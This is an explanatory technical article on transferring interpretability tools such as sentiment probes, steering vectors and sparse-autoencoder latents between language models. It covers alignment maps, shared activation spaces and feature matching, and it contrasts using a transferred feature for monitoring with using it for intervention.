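# Transferring interpretability features between neural networks: monitoring versus intervention

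## What does it mean to carry a feature from one model to another?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the list through a stack of layers that keep revising it. Interpretability researchers study these intermediate numbers and have found patterns in them that track concepts, such as whether a film review is favourable or whether a request is harmful. They use the patterns to watch for a concept and to push a model's output towards it or away from it. A feature is a property that a model represents internally in this way. Each pattern is specific to the network in which researchers found it. Carrying a feature means taking the tool that captures it in one network, the source model, and using that tool in another, the target model.

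### Finding sentiment inside a model

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) compares the small models Llama-3.2-3B, from Meta, and Qwen3-4B, from Alibaba. Both can tell a happy review from a sad one. Suppose a researcher wants to know how Llama does it.

Researchers look for features in a network's activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at a given layer for a given input. Both models are transformers, and in a transformer researchers usually take the activation from the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its result back. In Llama-3.2-3B the stream holds 3,072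 numbers at every token, so an activation is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space.

The researcher now feeds in a few hundred happy reviews and a few hundred sad ones, and records the activation at the last token of each. Subtracting the average sad activation from the average happy one gives the mean difference. This is an example of a direction, a vector in activation space associated with a concept. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for such directions in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of small open models. They tried five methods, which found largely similar directions. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the mean difference and the weights of a trained classifier had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Pythia also relied on its sentiment direction to classify film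 reviews. When they removed it from the model's activations, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy.

A direction can serve as a probe, which is a simple, usually linear classifier that predicts a property from activations. The score for an activation $h$ and a direction $w$ is the dot product $w \cdot h$. If the probe is for happiness, for example, a high score means "happy". Probe quality is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built probes for sentiment and truthfulness in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98.

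The same vector can also be used for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. Sadeghi and Becker replace $h$ with $h + a\|h\|w$, where $w$ has length 1 and $a$ sets the size of the edit as a fraction of the activation's length. They then measure how much the odds of positive words over negative words change. Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of an enthusiastic film review and added increasingly large negative multiples of the sentiment direction. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed mostly coherent.

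Means and classifiers need labelled examples and yield one direction at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels and yields a great many. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a latent, and it has two halves. An encoder computes how active latent $i$ is,

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

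where ReLU turns negative values into zero, and a decoder direction $d_i$ writes the latent back into the reconstruction $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activity of the latents, and the second penalty drives most of the $f_i$ to zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Fewer than 300 latents were active at an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

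### Monitoring and intervention

Templeton and colleagues set two conditions for trusting a latent's label. The concept should reliably be present in the text when the latent is active, and changing the latent's activity by hand should change the model's behaviour accordingly. A latent can pass one of these tests and fail the other. The first test corresponds to using a carried feature for monitoring, and the second to using it for intervention.

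Monitoring computes a score from the activations and leaves the model unchanged, so Llama writes the same words whether the sentiment probe is on or off. Intervention edits the activation, and every later layer computes with the edited values.

Mistakes therefore have different consequences in monitoring and in steering. A bad score produces a false alarm or a missed one, and an operator can ignore it, but a bad edit changes the model's computation, as does anything the vector contains besides sentiment. Monitoring is also less sensitive to scale. AUROC depends only on the order of the examples, so doubling every score or adding a constant doesn't change it (though a fixed alarm threshold would need resetting), whereas doubling a steering vector doubles the size of the edit. So a steering result means little without its side effect, which is the change the intervention causes on text unrelated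 to the concept. Sadeghi and Becker measure it as the average shift in next-token probabilities on neutral sentences, and compare steering directions only at equal side effect.

### Why a direction cannot simply be copied

Suppose the researcher has a good sentiment direction for Llama and wants to use it in Qwen. Llama's direction has 3,072 entries and Qwen's activations have 2,560, so their dot product is undefined. The models also differ in depth. Llama has 28 layers and Qwen has 36, and layer 14 of Llama may not do the same job as layer 14, or layer 18, of Qwen. The tokenizers differ too. One may keep "unwatchable" whole while the other splits it into three tokens, so the fifth token may cover different text in each model. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models only at points where all the models' tokenizers end a token.

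Scale can differ greatly between models. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the average variance per dimension among texts of the same class was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. An alarm threshold or a raw steering vector from one model would be meaningless in the other.

Even if all of this matched, the copied direction would still fail, because the two models would use different bases, so the same coordinate would mean different things in each. For example, suppose each activation consists of two numbers. In model A, the first represents sentiment and the second represents formality, so a happy review gives (3, 1) and a sad one gives (−3, 1). Model B does the same computation with its axes rotated 90 degrees, so the happy review gives (−1, 3) and the sad one gives (−1, −3). A's sentiment direction is (1, 0). Used as a probe in B, it scores both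 reviews at −1 and can't distinguish them. Used for steering in B, it changes the wrong property. Adding (6, 0) turns a sad review happy in A, but it moves B's sad review to (5, −3), which is just as sad and much less formal.

Real transformers allow the same freedom. Elhage, Nanda and their co-authors pointed out that rotating the residual stream, together with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives the algebra. If a rotation matrix $Q$ turns each activation $h$ into $hQ$, and each matrix $W$ that reads from the stream becomes $Q^{\top}W$, then the product $(hQ)(Q^{\top}W)$ still equals $hW$. The only complication is the normalisation step between the stream and these matrices. Little in training therefore pushes two models towards the same axes.

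*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) shows how far apart the axes end up. McCann compared nine copies of Pythia-70m with the same width, depth and tokenizer, trained from different random seeds. For most layers, an SAE from one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess would. After he fitted a single rotation between the two copies, the same SAE explained 85 to 99% of the variance. The fitted rotations looked statistically like random ones. He also built a sentiment steering vector from 20 positive and 20 negative sentences in one copy and added it to the others without correcting for the rotation. It changed their next-token predictions more than the source's, but this measure doesn't show whether the sentiment changed. McCann is a single independent researcher and worked with very small models, so the size of the effect in larger ones is unknown.

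The coordinates are not wholly arbitrary in practice. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that some are special, and tentatively attributed this to Adam, the standard training algorithm. But a coordinate that is special in one model does not necessarily have the same meaning in another.

Carrying a direction therefore requires an alignment map, which is a function (usually linear or affine) that translates the source model's activations into the target's. How well the map can work depends on how similar the two models are.

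### Two levels of correspondence

Two models can be alike in a loose or a strict sense. The loose sense is concept-level correspondence, in which both models separate the same inputs by the same broad concept, whether or not their individual features match. The strict sense is full-resolution matching, in which each feature, or the whole activation, can replace its counterpart in the other model.

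Llama and Qwen could both sort happy reviews from sad ones almost perfectly, yet SAEs trained on them could learn different latents. Llama's SAE might have latents for praise of the acting, gratitude and boredom, while Qwen's might have latents for recommendations, sarcasm and complaints about price. Adding up the happy latents and subtracting the sad ones would give the same verdict on most reviews in both models, but Llama's gratitude latent would have no counterpart in Qwen. Sentiment may well divide into several features even within one model. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single direction may not capture all of it, and looks for variation with usage while the event described stays fixed.

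Kim and colleagues measured both levels for this pair. They translated four models, including Llama and Qwen, into one shared space and trained a single sentiment probe there. Its AUROC ranged from 0.86 to 0.96 across the four models, compared with 0.87 to 0.94 for probes built separately in each, so little is lost at the level of the concept. They also trained one SAE on the shared space, with 32 latents active at each point in a text. On identical text, Llama and Qwen had an overlap of 0.60 (the latents active in both, divided by those active in either), or about 24 of the 32. That is far more than chance, which would give almost none, but about a quarter of the active latents still differ. This is a favourable case, because Kim and colleagues had first screened out models that aligned poorly.

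Mismatched latents are only weak evidence that two models differ, because the mismatch comes partly from the SAEs themselves. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, note that separately trained SAEs disagree on most latents even when only their random starting points differ. When they trained one SAE jointly on four models, its latents correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as latents from separate SAEs that were matched after training.

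### What rebuilding costs

The main reason to carry a feature from one model to another is to avoid the work of building a new monitor for each. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, write that monitoring a new model's activations may require collecting labelled activations, choosing a layer, and fitting and validating a new probe. They add that companies already run such probes in public products to catch misuse, and that updating a model can degrade its existing probes. A portable probe would also let people develop a monitor on a model whose internals they can inspect, then use it on one to which they have only restricted access.

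Dictionaries take more work to build. Someone has to train the SAE, generate a description for each latent, and check the descriptions, and the larger published collections have millions of latents. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) call this burden a "transparency tax" and claim that aligning a new model to an already labelled dictionary cuts it by one to two orders of magnitude. The alignment can require little data. Kim and colleagues used about 10,000 unlabelled text positions to attach a new model to their shared space.

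Carrying a tool from one model to another saves less work if the tool needs checking. The probes that Bakker and Louizos carried between models kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC on average, but results varied widely. For a probe that predicts the correct answer to a quiz question, AUROC went from 99.4% to 99.2% on one set of science questions and from 89.1% to 72.5% on TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Finding out how well a probe carried over takes labelled examples from the target model, and a major reason to carry a probe is to avoid needing them.

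### The claim and what would test it

Concept-level correspondence between two models is enough to carry a monitor from one to the other. Precise intervention needs full-resolution matching.

"Precise" here means that the carried vector changes sentiment about as much as the target's own vector would, with the same level of side effects. The most direct support for the claim would come from testing both uses on one pair of models with one alignment map. If the carried sentiment probe works nearly as well as Qwen's own while the carried steering vector falls well short, the result fits the claim but doesn't establish it, because steering could fall short for another reason, such as a poorly chosen layer. The claim also predicts that a finer match would make the steering work but hardly affect the probe.

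Either half of this claim could be wrong. The TruthfulQA result counts against the first half, since the target models' own probes did well on a property that the transferred probes detected poorly. The second half would be weakened if steering through a coarse match were as strong and clean as native steering. Puri and colleagues report steering Llama models with concepts from a Gemma dictionary, using only a rotation fitted on ordinary text. This may not count against the second half, though, because a simple map isn't necessarily a coarse match. McCann's rotation is a single matrix, and it restored almost the whole activation.

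Results from different pairs of models are also hard to compare. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used linear maps to carry probes between two Pythia models and steering vectors between two Gemma models, so any gap between the probe and steering results could come from the models. Some models are harder to steer than others. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) applied one recipe for sentiment steering to three models and found that the response varied across architectures. A weak effect in the target may therefore have nothing to do with the transfer, so the fair comparison is with the native baseline, the result of the same tool built directly in the target model. Sadeghi and Becker express this comparison as a ratio. For probes, they take the amount by which the carried probe's AUROC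 exceeds 0.5 and divide it by the same quantity for the native probe. For steering, they divide the carried vector's effect by the native vector's effect at the same level of side effects. A ratio of 1 means that the carried tool does as well as the native one.

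## How are two models' internal representations matched?

Researchers match two models using pairs of activations, one from each model, computed on the same text. The pairs need no labels, because the fitting doesn't use the text's subject. But researchers must decide which token and layer in one model correspond to which token and layer in the other.

### Pairing tokens

The simplest choice is to use only the last token of each text, as Sadeghi and Becker do. In these models an activation depends only on the text up to its own token, so only the last one can reflect the whole text. But this yields only one pair of activations per text. Kim and colleagues get about twelve pairs per document by using the points where all the source models' tokenizers end a token. Ognev and colleagues move through all the token sequences in parallel, extending whichever stretch of text is shortest until every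 model's stretch covers the same characters. If "unwatchable" is one token in Llama and three in Qwen, the stretch ends after Qwen's third token, and the pair consists of each model's last activation in that stretch.

Puri and colleagues skip the matching and keep the highest value each coordinate reaches anywhere in the text. This works with any tokenizer but discards position. The result can combine one coordinate's value at the first word with another's at the last, so it may not be an activation the model ever computed.

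### Linear maps and rotations

An affine map predicts the target's activation from the source's:

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b.$$

Sadeghi and Becker fit it by ridge regression on neutral text. Ridge regression chooses $M$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \left\| h_B^{(i)} - M h_A^{(i)} - b \right\|^2 + \lambda \|M\|_F^2,$$

where $i$ runs over the texts and the last term penalises large weights. The solution has a closed form. After subtracting the means, $M = C_{BA}(C_{AA} + \lambda I)^{-1}$, where $C_{AA}$ sums the products of A's coordinates with one another over all texts and $C_{BA}$ sums the products of B's coordinates with A's. The penalty matters because a map from Llama-3.2-3B to Qwen3-4B has 2,560 × 3,072 weights, or about 7.9 million, and many of Llama's coordinates rise and fall together. Without it the fit would be unstable.

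The map recovers only the part of B's activation that is a linear function of A's. $M$ has no inverse when the widths differ, so Sadeghi and Becker fit a second map from B to A. Even at equal widths, the two regressions wouldn't undo each other. Suppose each model had one coordinate with variance 1, and the correlation between them was 0.6. With a negligible penalty, the best map in either direction would multiply by 0.6, so an activation mapped from A to B and back would return at 36% of its original size. Both maps are needed in practice because probes and steering vectors follow different rules when they move between models.

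Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, a version of the stitching study mentioned earlier, train the two maps together so that they come close to inverting each other. With $T_{\uparrow}$ going from the smaller model A to the larger model B and $T_{\downarrow}$ going back, the loss is

$$\|T_{\uparrow}h_A - h_B\|^2 + \|T_{\downarrow}h_B - h_A\|^2 + \alpha\left(\|T_{\downarrow}T_{\uparrow}h_A - h_A\|^2 + \|T_{\uparrow}T_{\downarrow}h_B - h_B\|^2\right).$$

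One test of the maps runs the lower layers of one model, translates the activations, and has the upper layers of the other model finish the prediction. On web text, Gemma-2-2B alone has a next-token loss of 2.52 and Gemma-2-9B has 2.36 (lower is better). Translating activations from the 2B model into the 9B model gave a loss of 3.28, much worse than either. Translating them into the 9B model's space and back gave 2.53, only 0.01 above the 2B model's own loss. An accurate round trip is therefore weak evidence that the receiving model can use the translated activations. Part of the one-way gap is due to width, because a linear map from a narrow model can reach only a subspace of the wider model's activations, with no more dimensions than the narrow model has.

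The orthogonal Procrustes method allows much less freedom. It permits only a rotation or reflection. If the rows of $H_A$ and $H_B$ hold the two models' activations for the same texts, it finds

$$Q = \arg\min_{Q^{\top}Q = I} \|H_A Q - H_B\|_F^2 = UV^{\top},$$

where $U$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition $H_A^{\top}H_B = USV^{\top}$. At equal widths the inverse of $Q$ is its transpose, so one matrix serves both directions.

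The two-number example from the previous section shows the constraint's drawback. A happy review was (3, 1) in model A and (−1, 3) in model B, and a sad one was (−3, 1) and (−1, −3). Procrustes recovers the 90-degree rotation exactly. Now suppose that B stored sentiment at ten times the scale, with the reviews at (−1, 30) and (−1, −30). An affine map would still fit both points. Procrustes would find the same rotation and predict (−1, 3) for the happy review, putting sentiment on the correct axis but at a tenth of its size. A probe could still work, but a steering vector would be far too weak without rescaling.

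If the widths differ, the matrix either embeds the narrower space in the wider one or drops some of the wider one's dimensions, so it can't be a full rotation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) still uses such a matrix to carry concept vectors between models of different widths, and argues that language and vision models "agree approximately up to a rotation". Puri and colleagues compared Procrustes with four other methods, including ordinary linear regression, and found it best for both retrieving and steering concepts. They first scaled every activation to length 1, so the fit used only angles. Their result suggests that regression's extra freedom can worsen results, perhaps because it fits noise, although their max-pooled data differ from the other studies' data.

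### Distances to shared anchors

*Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) introduced a way to match models' representations without fitting a map between them. A relative representation describes an activation by its similarity to the model's activations on each of a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. Every model processes the same anchors, so the tenth number is always the similarity to the tenth anchor, whatever the model's width.

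Bakker and Louizos use the angle between activations. For layer $\ell$ and anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$, the one-layer construction is

$$r_\ell(x) = \big[s(h_\ell(x), h_\ell(a_1)), \dots, s(h_\ell(x), h_\ell(a_k))\big], \qquad s(u,v) = \arccos\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

In the toy model A, the first coordinate is sentiment and the second is formality. Three texts serve as anchors: a rave review at (1, 0), a legal contract at (0, 1) and a hostile review at (−1, 0). A new review at (1.73, 1) is 30 degrees from the rave review, 60 from the contract and 150 from the hostile review, so its relative representation is (30, 60, 150). Model B rotates all of A's representations by 90 degrees and doubles their length. This moves the anchors to (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), and the new review to (−2, 3.46). All the coordinates change, but the angles are still 30, 60 and 150, so a probe that subtracts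 the first angle from the third gives 120 in both models.

This works because rotation and uniform scaling preserve angles, and *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023) states that assumption. Suppose instead that B rotated the axes and tripled only the sentiment axis. The angles would become about 11, 79 and 169, and the probe's score would rise from 120 to 158. Happy reviews would still score above sad ones, but a threshold set in A would be wrong in B. A constant shift of all activations would change the angles too. The method also loses any information in the strength of the activation, because a review at (3.46, 2) has the same representation as the one at (1.73, 1).

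The one-layer version still needs a choice of layer in each model. Bakker and Louizos's main method removes that choice by joining the activations of all $L$ layers into one long vector before measuring angles:

$$g(x) = \big[h_0(x), \dots, h_{L-1}(x)\big], \qquad R(x) = \big[s(g(x), g(a_1)), \dots, s(g(x), g(a_k))\big].$$

$g(x)$ has 86,016 entries for Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers of width 3,072, and 92,160 entries for Qwen3-4B. With 300 anchors, each becomes a list of 300 similarities. This version doesn't show how much each layer contributed to a similarity. Layers whose activation vectors have larger norms also count for more, because the dot product of two joined vectors is the sum of the dot products at each layer.

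Matching requires little data. Bakker and Louizos use 300 anchors for their quiz and mathematics tasks and 600 for safety monitoring, drawn from each task's training texts. Adding a new target model requires running it once over the anchors, with no labels and no trained component.

The output is a set of coordinates to read. Steering needs a vector in the model's own activation space, and a list of angles is not one, so there is no direct way to write a change back. There is an indirect way. *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection* (2024) starts from cosines, which the angles determine, and multiplies them by the inverse of the target's anchor matrix:

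$$Y = X_{\mathrm{rel}}\,(A_Y^{\top})^{-1}.$$

In the toy example, with anchors scaled to length 1, this turns B's three cosines back into (−0.5, 0.87), which has the right direction but not the original length of 4. With 300 anchors and 3,072 dimensions, the matrix has no true inverse. A pseudo-inverse would return a vector within the anchors' span, which has at most 300 dimensions, so any part of the edit outside that span would be lost.

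### A shared space with one adapter pair per model

Maps between pairs of models multiply quickly. Five models have 20 ordered pairs, each with its own map. Kim and colleagues instead connect every model to one shared space of 3,072 dimensions, which they call the Universal Activation Bus. Each model $m$ has an encoder $E_m$ into the space and a decoder $D_m$ out of it:

$$E_m(h) = \Phi^{\mathrm{in}}\big(A_m^{\mathrm{enc}} N_m(h)\big), \qquad D_m(z) = N_m^{-1}\big(A_m^{\mathrm{dec}}\,\Phi^{\mathrm{out}}(z)\big).$$

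The function $N_m$ gives every coordinate the same scale and reduces the correlations between them, so that a model with very large activations doesn't dominate. The matrices $A_m^{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $A_m^{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the model's adapter pair. All the models share the small nonlinear networks $\Phi^{\mathrm{in}}$ and $\Phi^{\mathrm{out}}$. To translate from model $m$ to model $n$, one encodes with $E_m$ and decodes with $D_n$.

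Training adds up three losses. Self-reconstruction penalises the difference between an activation and its version after encoding and decoding within the same model. Cross-reconstruction does the same for an activation that goes in through one model and comes out through another. The third loss is contrastive. For text $i$ in a batch, it is

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(z_m(x_i), z_n(x_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(z_m(x_i), z_n(x_j))/\tau\big)},$$

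where $z_m(x)$ is the encoded activation and $\tau = 0.07$. It falls when two models' encodings of the same text are closer together than their encodings of different texts. Reconstruction alone wouldn't guarantee this. Kim and colleagues trained the system on 1.42 million matched positions from web pages, instructions, code and mathematics, with Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B as the source models. The language models themselves stayed frozen.

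Adding a new model leaves the shared networks and all existing adapters unchanged. Training adjusts only the new model's pair of adapters, so that its encoding of a text is close to the average of the source models' encodings and its original activation can be recovered from that encoding. OLMo-2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, was added this way.

The main measure of alignment is retrieval, which takes a text's encoding from one model and finds the nearest of 3,600 encodings from another model by cosine similarity. On held-out text of the same kinds as the training data, the nearest encoding came from the same text at least 99.6% of the time for every pair of models, including pairs with OLMo. On texts chosen for nine behaviours and topics, such as refusal, toxicity and sentiment, this fell to 61–79%. Those sets contain many similar texts, and the right one was among the nearest ten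 in 80–91% of cases. Kim and colleagues also used mean differences to compute a direction for each behaviour or topic in every model's encodings. Directions for the same behaviour or topic were similar but not identical across models, with an average cosine similarity of 0.815 (an angle of about 35 degrees), while the similarity between directions for different ones was roughly zero.

### A shared sparse dictionary

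The shared space of the Bus is dense, meaning that its individual coordinates carry no particular meaning. A shared sparse dictionary tries to match the models latent by latent. In Ognev and colleagues' SharedSAE, each model has its own encoder and decoder around a common list of latents. The encoder gives model $m$ a non-negative vector $a_m$ with one entry per latent. The method then selects a single set of active latents for all the models,

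$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\right),$$

and each decoder rebuilds its model's activation from those latents only. The division by length stops the model with the largest numbers from determining the choice. Like the Bus, the method needs matched text from all the models. It discards whatever the chosen latents can't express.

Forcing every latent to serve every model could hide real differences between them. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) handles this by splitting the dictionary. One part has a decoder common to all the models, and another part has a private decoder for each, so that a concept found in only one model has somewhere to go:

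$$\hat{a}_i = z_i^{\mathrm{sh}} D^{\mathrm{sh}} + z_i^{\mathrm{pr}} D_i^{\mathrm{pr}}.$$

### Pairing layers

Most of these methods need a layer from each model, usually at the same relative depth. Kim and colleagues take the halfway point, which is layer 14 of 28 in Llama and layer 18 of 36 in Qwen. Varying the depth between a quarter and three quarters barely affected how well the Bus reconstructed OLMo. Chen and colleagues instead fix a layer in the smaller model and search the larger one for the layer whose activations correlate best with it. They paired layer 6 of 12 in the smallest GPT-2 with layer 10 of 24 in GPT-2 medium, where equal relative depth would have given layer 12.

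Both approaches assume that each layer has a single counterpart. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, drop that assumption. Their method, MATCHA, builds each target layer from a weighted average of all the source layers and learns the weights. Let $X$ hold the source model's last-token activations, one row for each of its $L_s$ layers. The weights form a matrix with a row for each of the $L_t$ target layers:

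$$\alpha(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q\,(XW^K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) \in \mathbb{R}^{L_t \times L_s}.$$

Each row of $Q$ is a learned vector for one target layer, and each row of $XW^K$ is a $d$-dimensional summary of one source layer on the current prompt. Their dot product determines how much that source layer contributes, and the softmax makes each target layer's weights add up to 1. For example, target layer 18 might take 20% from source layer 13, 50% from layer 14 and 30% from layer 15 on one prompt, and a different mixture on another.

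A single matrix $W$ then maps the mixed activations $\alpha(X)X$ at every layer into the target's space, giving $Z = \alpha(X)XW$. A small network adds a correction, so the prediction is $Z + \mathrm{FF}(Z)$. Training minimises the squared error between this prediction and the target's real activations at all layers. Using one matrix for all layers is a strong simplification, but a plausible one, because every layer adds to the same residual stream.

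Sudakov and colleagues trained a map for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using about a thousand prompts. When they mapped a smaller model into a larger one, the true target activation was the nearest neighbour of the prediction 81% of the time. The same architecture with layers fixed at equal relative depth achieved 69%. These results aren't comparable with the 99.6% from the Bus, which used over a thousand times as many training positions and a loss designed for retrieval. The learned source-layer weights were mostly near equal relative depth but spread over a band of neighbouring layers. Retrieval was clearly worse when only the strongest source layer was kept for each target layer, or when every prompt used the same weights. Equal relative depth is therefore a decent approximation, but when a tool fails after being moved between single layers, the choice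 of layers may be part of the reason.

### Which models can be matched?

Not every pair of models aligns, so Kim and colleagues screened candidates before training the Bus. They fitted a ridge regression from each candidate's activations to Llama-3.2-3B's on 40,000 matched positions, then tested retrieval among 4,096 held-out positions, where random guessing would succeed about 0.02% of the time. They kept the models that scored above 50%. They also recorded the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for always predicting the average activation, and negative for predictions worse than that average.

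| Candidate | Retrieval | Variance explained, Llama to candidate | Variance explained, candidate to Llama | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 98.6% | 0.40 | 0.38 | yes |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 99.6% | 0.41 | 0.36 | yes |
| Falcon3-3B | 99.3% | 0.37 | 0.37 | yes |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98.9% | 0.35 | 0.44 | yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.7% | 0.18 | −0.03 | no |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0% | 0.10 | −0.04 | no |
| Mistral-7B | 2.6% | 0.04 | −0.05 | no |
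| Yi-1.5-6B | 4.7% | −0.06 | −0.10 | no |
| Apertus-8B | 0.1% | 0.30 | −1.33 | no |

Every candidate scored either at least 90% or at most 5%, and using Qwen as the reference instead of Llama gave the same split.

The screen uses no labels, so it can't favour models on which a particular probe happens to work, and anyone could run it before transferring a tool. But it limits what the later Bus results can show, because they describe models that had already passed a test of linear alignment, which five of these nine candidates failed. The ten further models that Kim and colleagues attached afterwards belong to the same four families as the source models. The screen also removed the loosely matched models, which would have been the most useful for testing whether monitoring can work with a looser match than intervention. The remaining candidates all scored between 98.6% and 99.6%, so the Bus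 results can't show how monitoring or intervention deteriorates as the match gets looser.

A failed screen doesn't prove that two models are incompatible, because the result depends on the matching method as well as on the models. The regression from Apertus to Llama failed badly, but the one from Llama to Apertus worked almost as well as the one from Llama to OLMo. That looks more like an unstable regression in one direction than a lack of shared structure. Ognev and colleagues successfully included a small Gemma-3 model in their shared dictionary, and Bakker and Louizos transferred probes between models that included a Mistral-7B. Some of these versions differ from the ones Kim and colleagues rejected, and Gemma may well be harder to match, since Sudakov and colleagues also got their weakest alignments on pairs involving a Gemma model.

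### Good retrieval with poor reconstruction

The four candidates that passed the screen had nearly perfect retrieval, but the ridge maps explained only 35 to 44% of the variance. Retrieval is much easier than reconstruction because the prediction only has to be closer to the right activation than to the wrong ones. Suppose a map recovers 40% of an activation's variance exactly and predicts zero for the rest. The prediction then has a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.63, with the true activation. If the recovered part consists of 400 equally strong, independent dimensions, the prediction's similarity to an unrelated text's activation is typically within about 0.03 of zero, so retrieval easily picks the right text despite the missing 60% of the variance.

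OLMo shows the same gap in the finished Bus. Its retrieval was above 99%, but its own encoder and decoder preserved only 0.73 to 0.77 of the variance, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for the other four models. Kim and colleagues attribute this to width, since OLMo's activations have 4,096 dimensions and the shared space has 3,072. Several of the wider models attached later also retained less, down to 0.59 for Qwen3-14B, although these models differed in family and architecture too. The gap was widest when they attached OLMo using only 3,000 positions. Retrieval was already about 89%, but the variance explained was −0.55, which means the reconstruction was worse than a constant guess.

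Retrieval and reconstruction test different parts of the system. Retrieval compares encodings within the shared space, so it tests only the encoder, while reconstruction tests the encoder and decoder together. A probe trained in the shared space also needs only the encoder, but a steering edit made there must pass through the decoder to reach the model. High retrieval is therefore better evidence for monitoring than for intervention, though monitoring can work without it. One of the older methods that Sudakov and colleagues tested, based on optimal transport, retrieved the right activation only 3 to 4% of the time. A probe for wrong answers still reached an AUROC of about 0.64 through it, compared with 0.66 to 0.69 through MATCHA.

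Missing variance can also matter less than its size suggests. When Kim and colleagues replaced OLMo's activation with the Bus reconstruction, the model's next-token loss rose by only 0.043, although the reconstruction had lost more than a quarter of the variance. Most of the lost information evidently helped little in predicting the next token. But an average over ordinary text can't show whether the lost part included something a particular steering vector relies on.

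## Do different models contain the same individual features?

To find out which features a map keeps and which it loses, researchers have to compare two models feature by feature. That only makes sense if features in one model have counterparts in the other. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024) gives one general reason to expect them. As Ognev and colleagues summarise it, models trained on similar data may learn related geometries, so that texts close together in one model are also close together in another. They add that the extent of this convergence is contested, citing *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), which re-examines it across modalities.

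Two models whose representations converge in this way could still have different individual features, because the same geometry can be divided into features in many ways. Chen and colleagues distinguish a strong form of universality, in which all good models learn the same representations, from a weak form, in which they share many features but not all. They consider the strong form unlikely. To test how many features two models share, researchers train SAEs on both and look for matching latents, so they need a rule for when two latents match.

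### When are two latents the same?

Researchers can compare either the latents' decoder directions or their activity. Decoder cosine is the cosine similarity between two decoder directions, so two different models need an alignment map first. Activation correlation compares how active the two latents are on the same text, and it works across models once their tokens are paired. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use a close relative of it. For latents with activities $h_j(t)$ and $h_k(t)$ at token $t$,

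$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\sum_t h_j(t)\,h_k(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t h_j(t)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t h_k(t)^2}},$$

which is 1 if the activities are proportional and 0 if the latents are never active together.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder cosine and activation similarity can disagree completely, even if both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly. Suppose one SAE has a latent for happy film reviews and another has a latent for happy restaurant reviews, and both write the same sentiment direction. Their decoder cosine is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. If every happy review in the sample is also informal, a latent that writes sentiment and a latent that writes informality could be active on the same reviews, with an activation similarity of 1 and a decoder cosine of 0.

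A shared label wouldn't resolve either case, because someone who saw only the texts might well label all four latents "positive review". Labels can also look convincing when there is little to describe. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and automatically written descriptions of the latents could still score well.

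The choice of measure matters for the difference between monitoring and intervention. Suvorikova and colleagues define a further measure, causal similarity, by removing each latent's contribution from the activation and comparing the resulting changes in the model's output. If the rest of the model were linear, with matrix $J$, this would be

$$s_{jk} = \rho_{jk}\,\frac{\langle Jd_j,\, Jd_k\rangle}{\|Jd_j\|\,\|Jd_k\|}.$$

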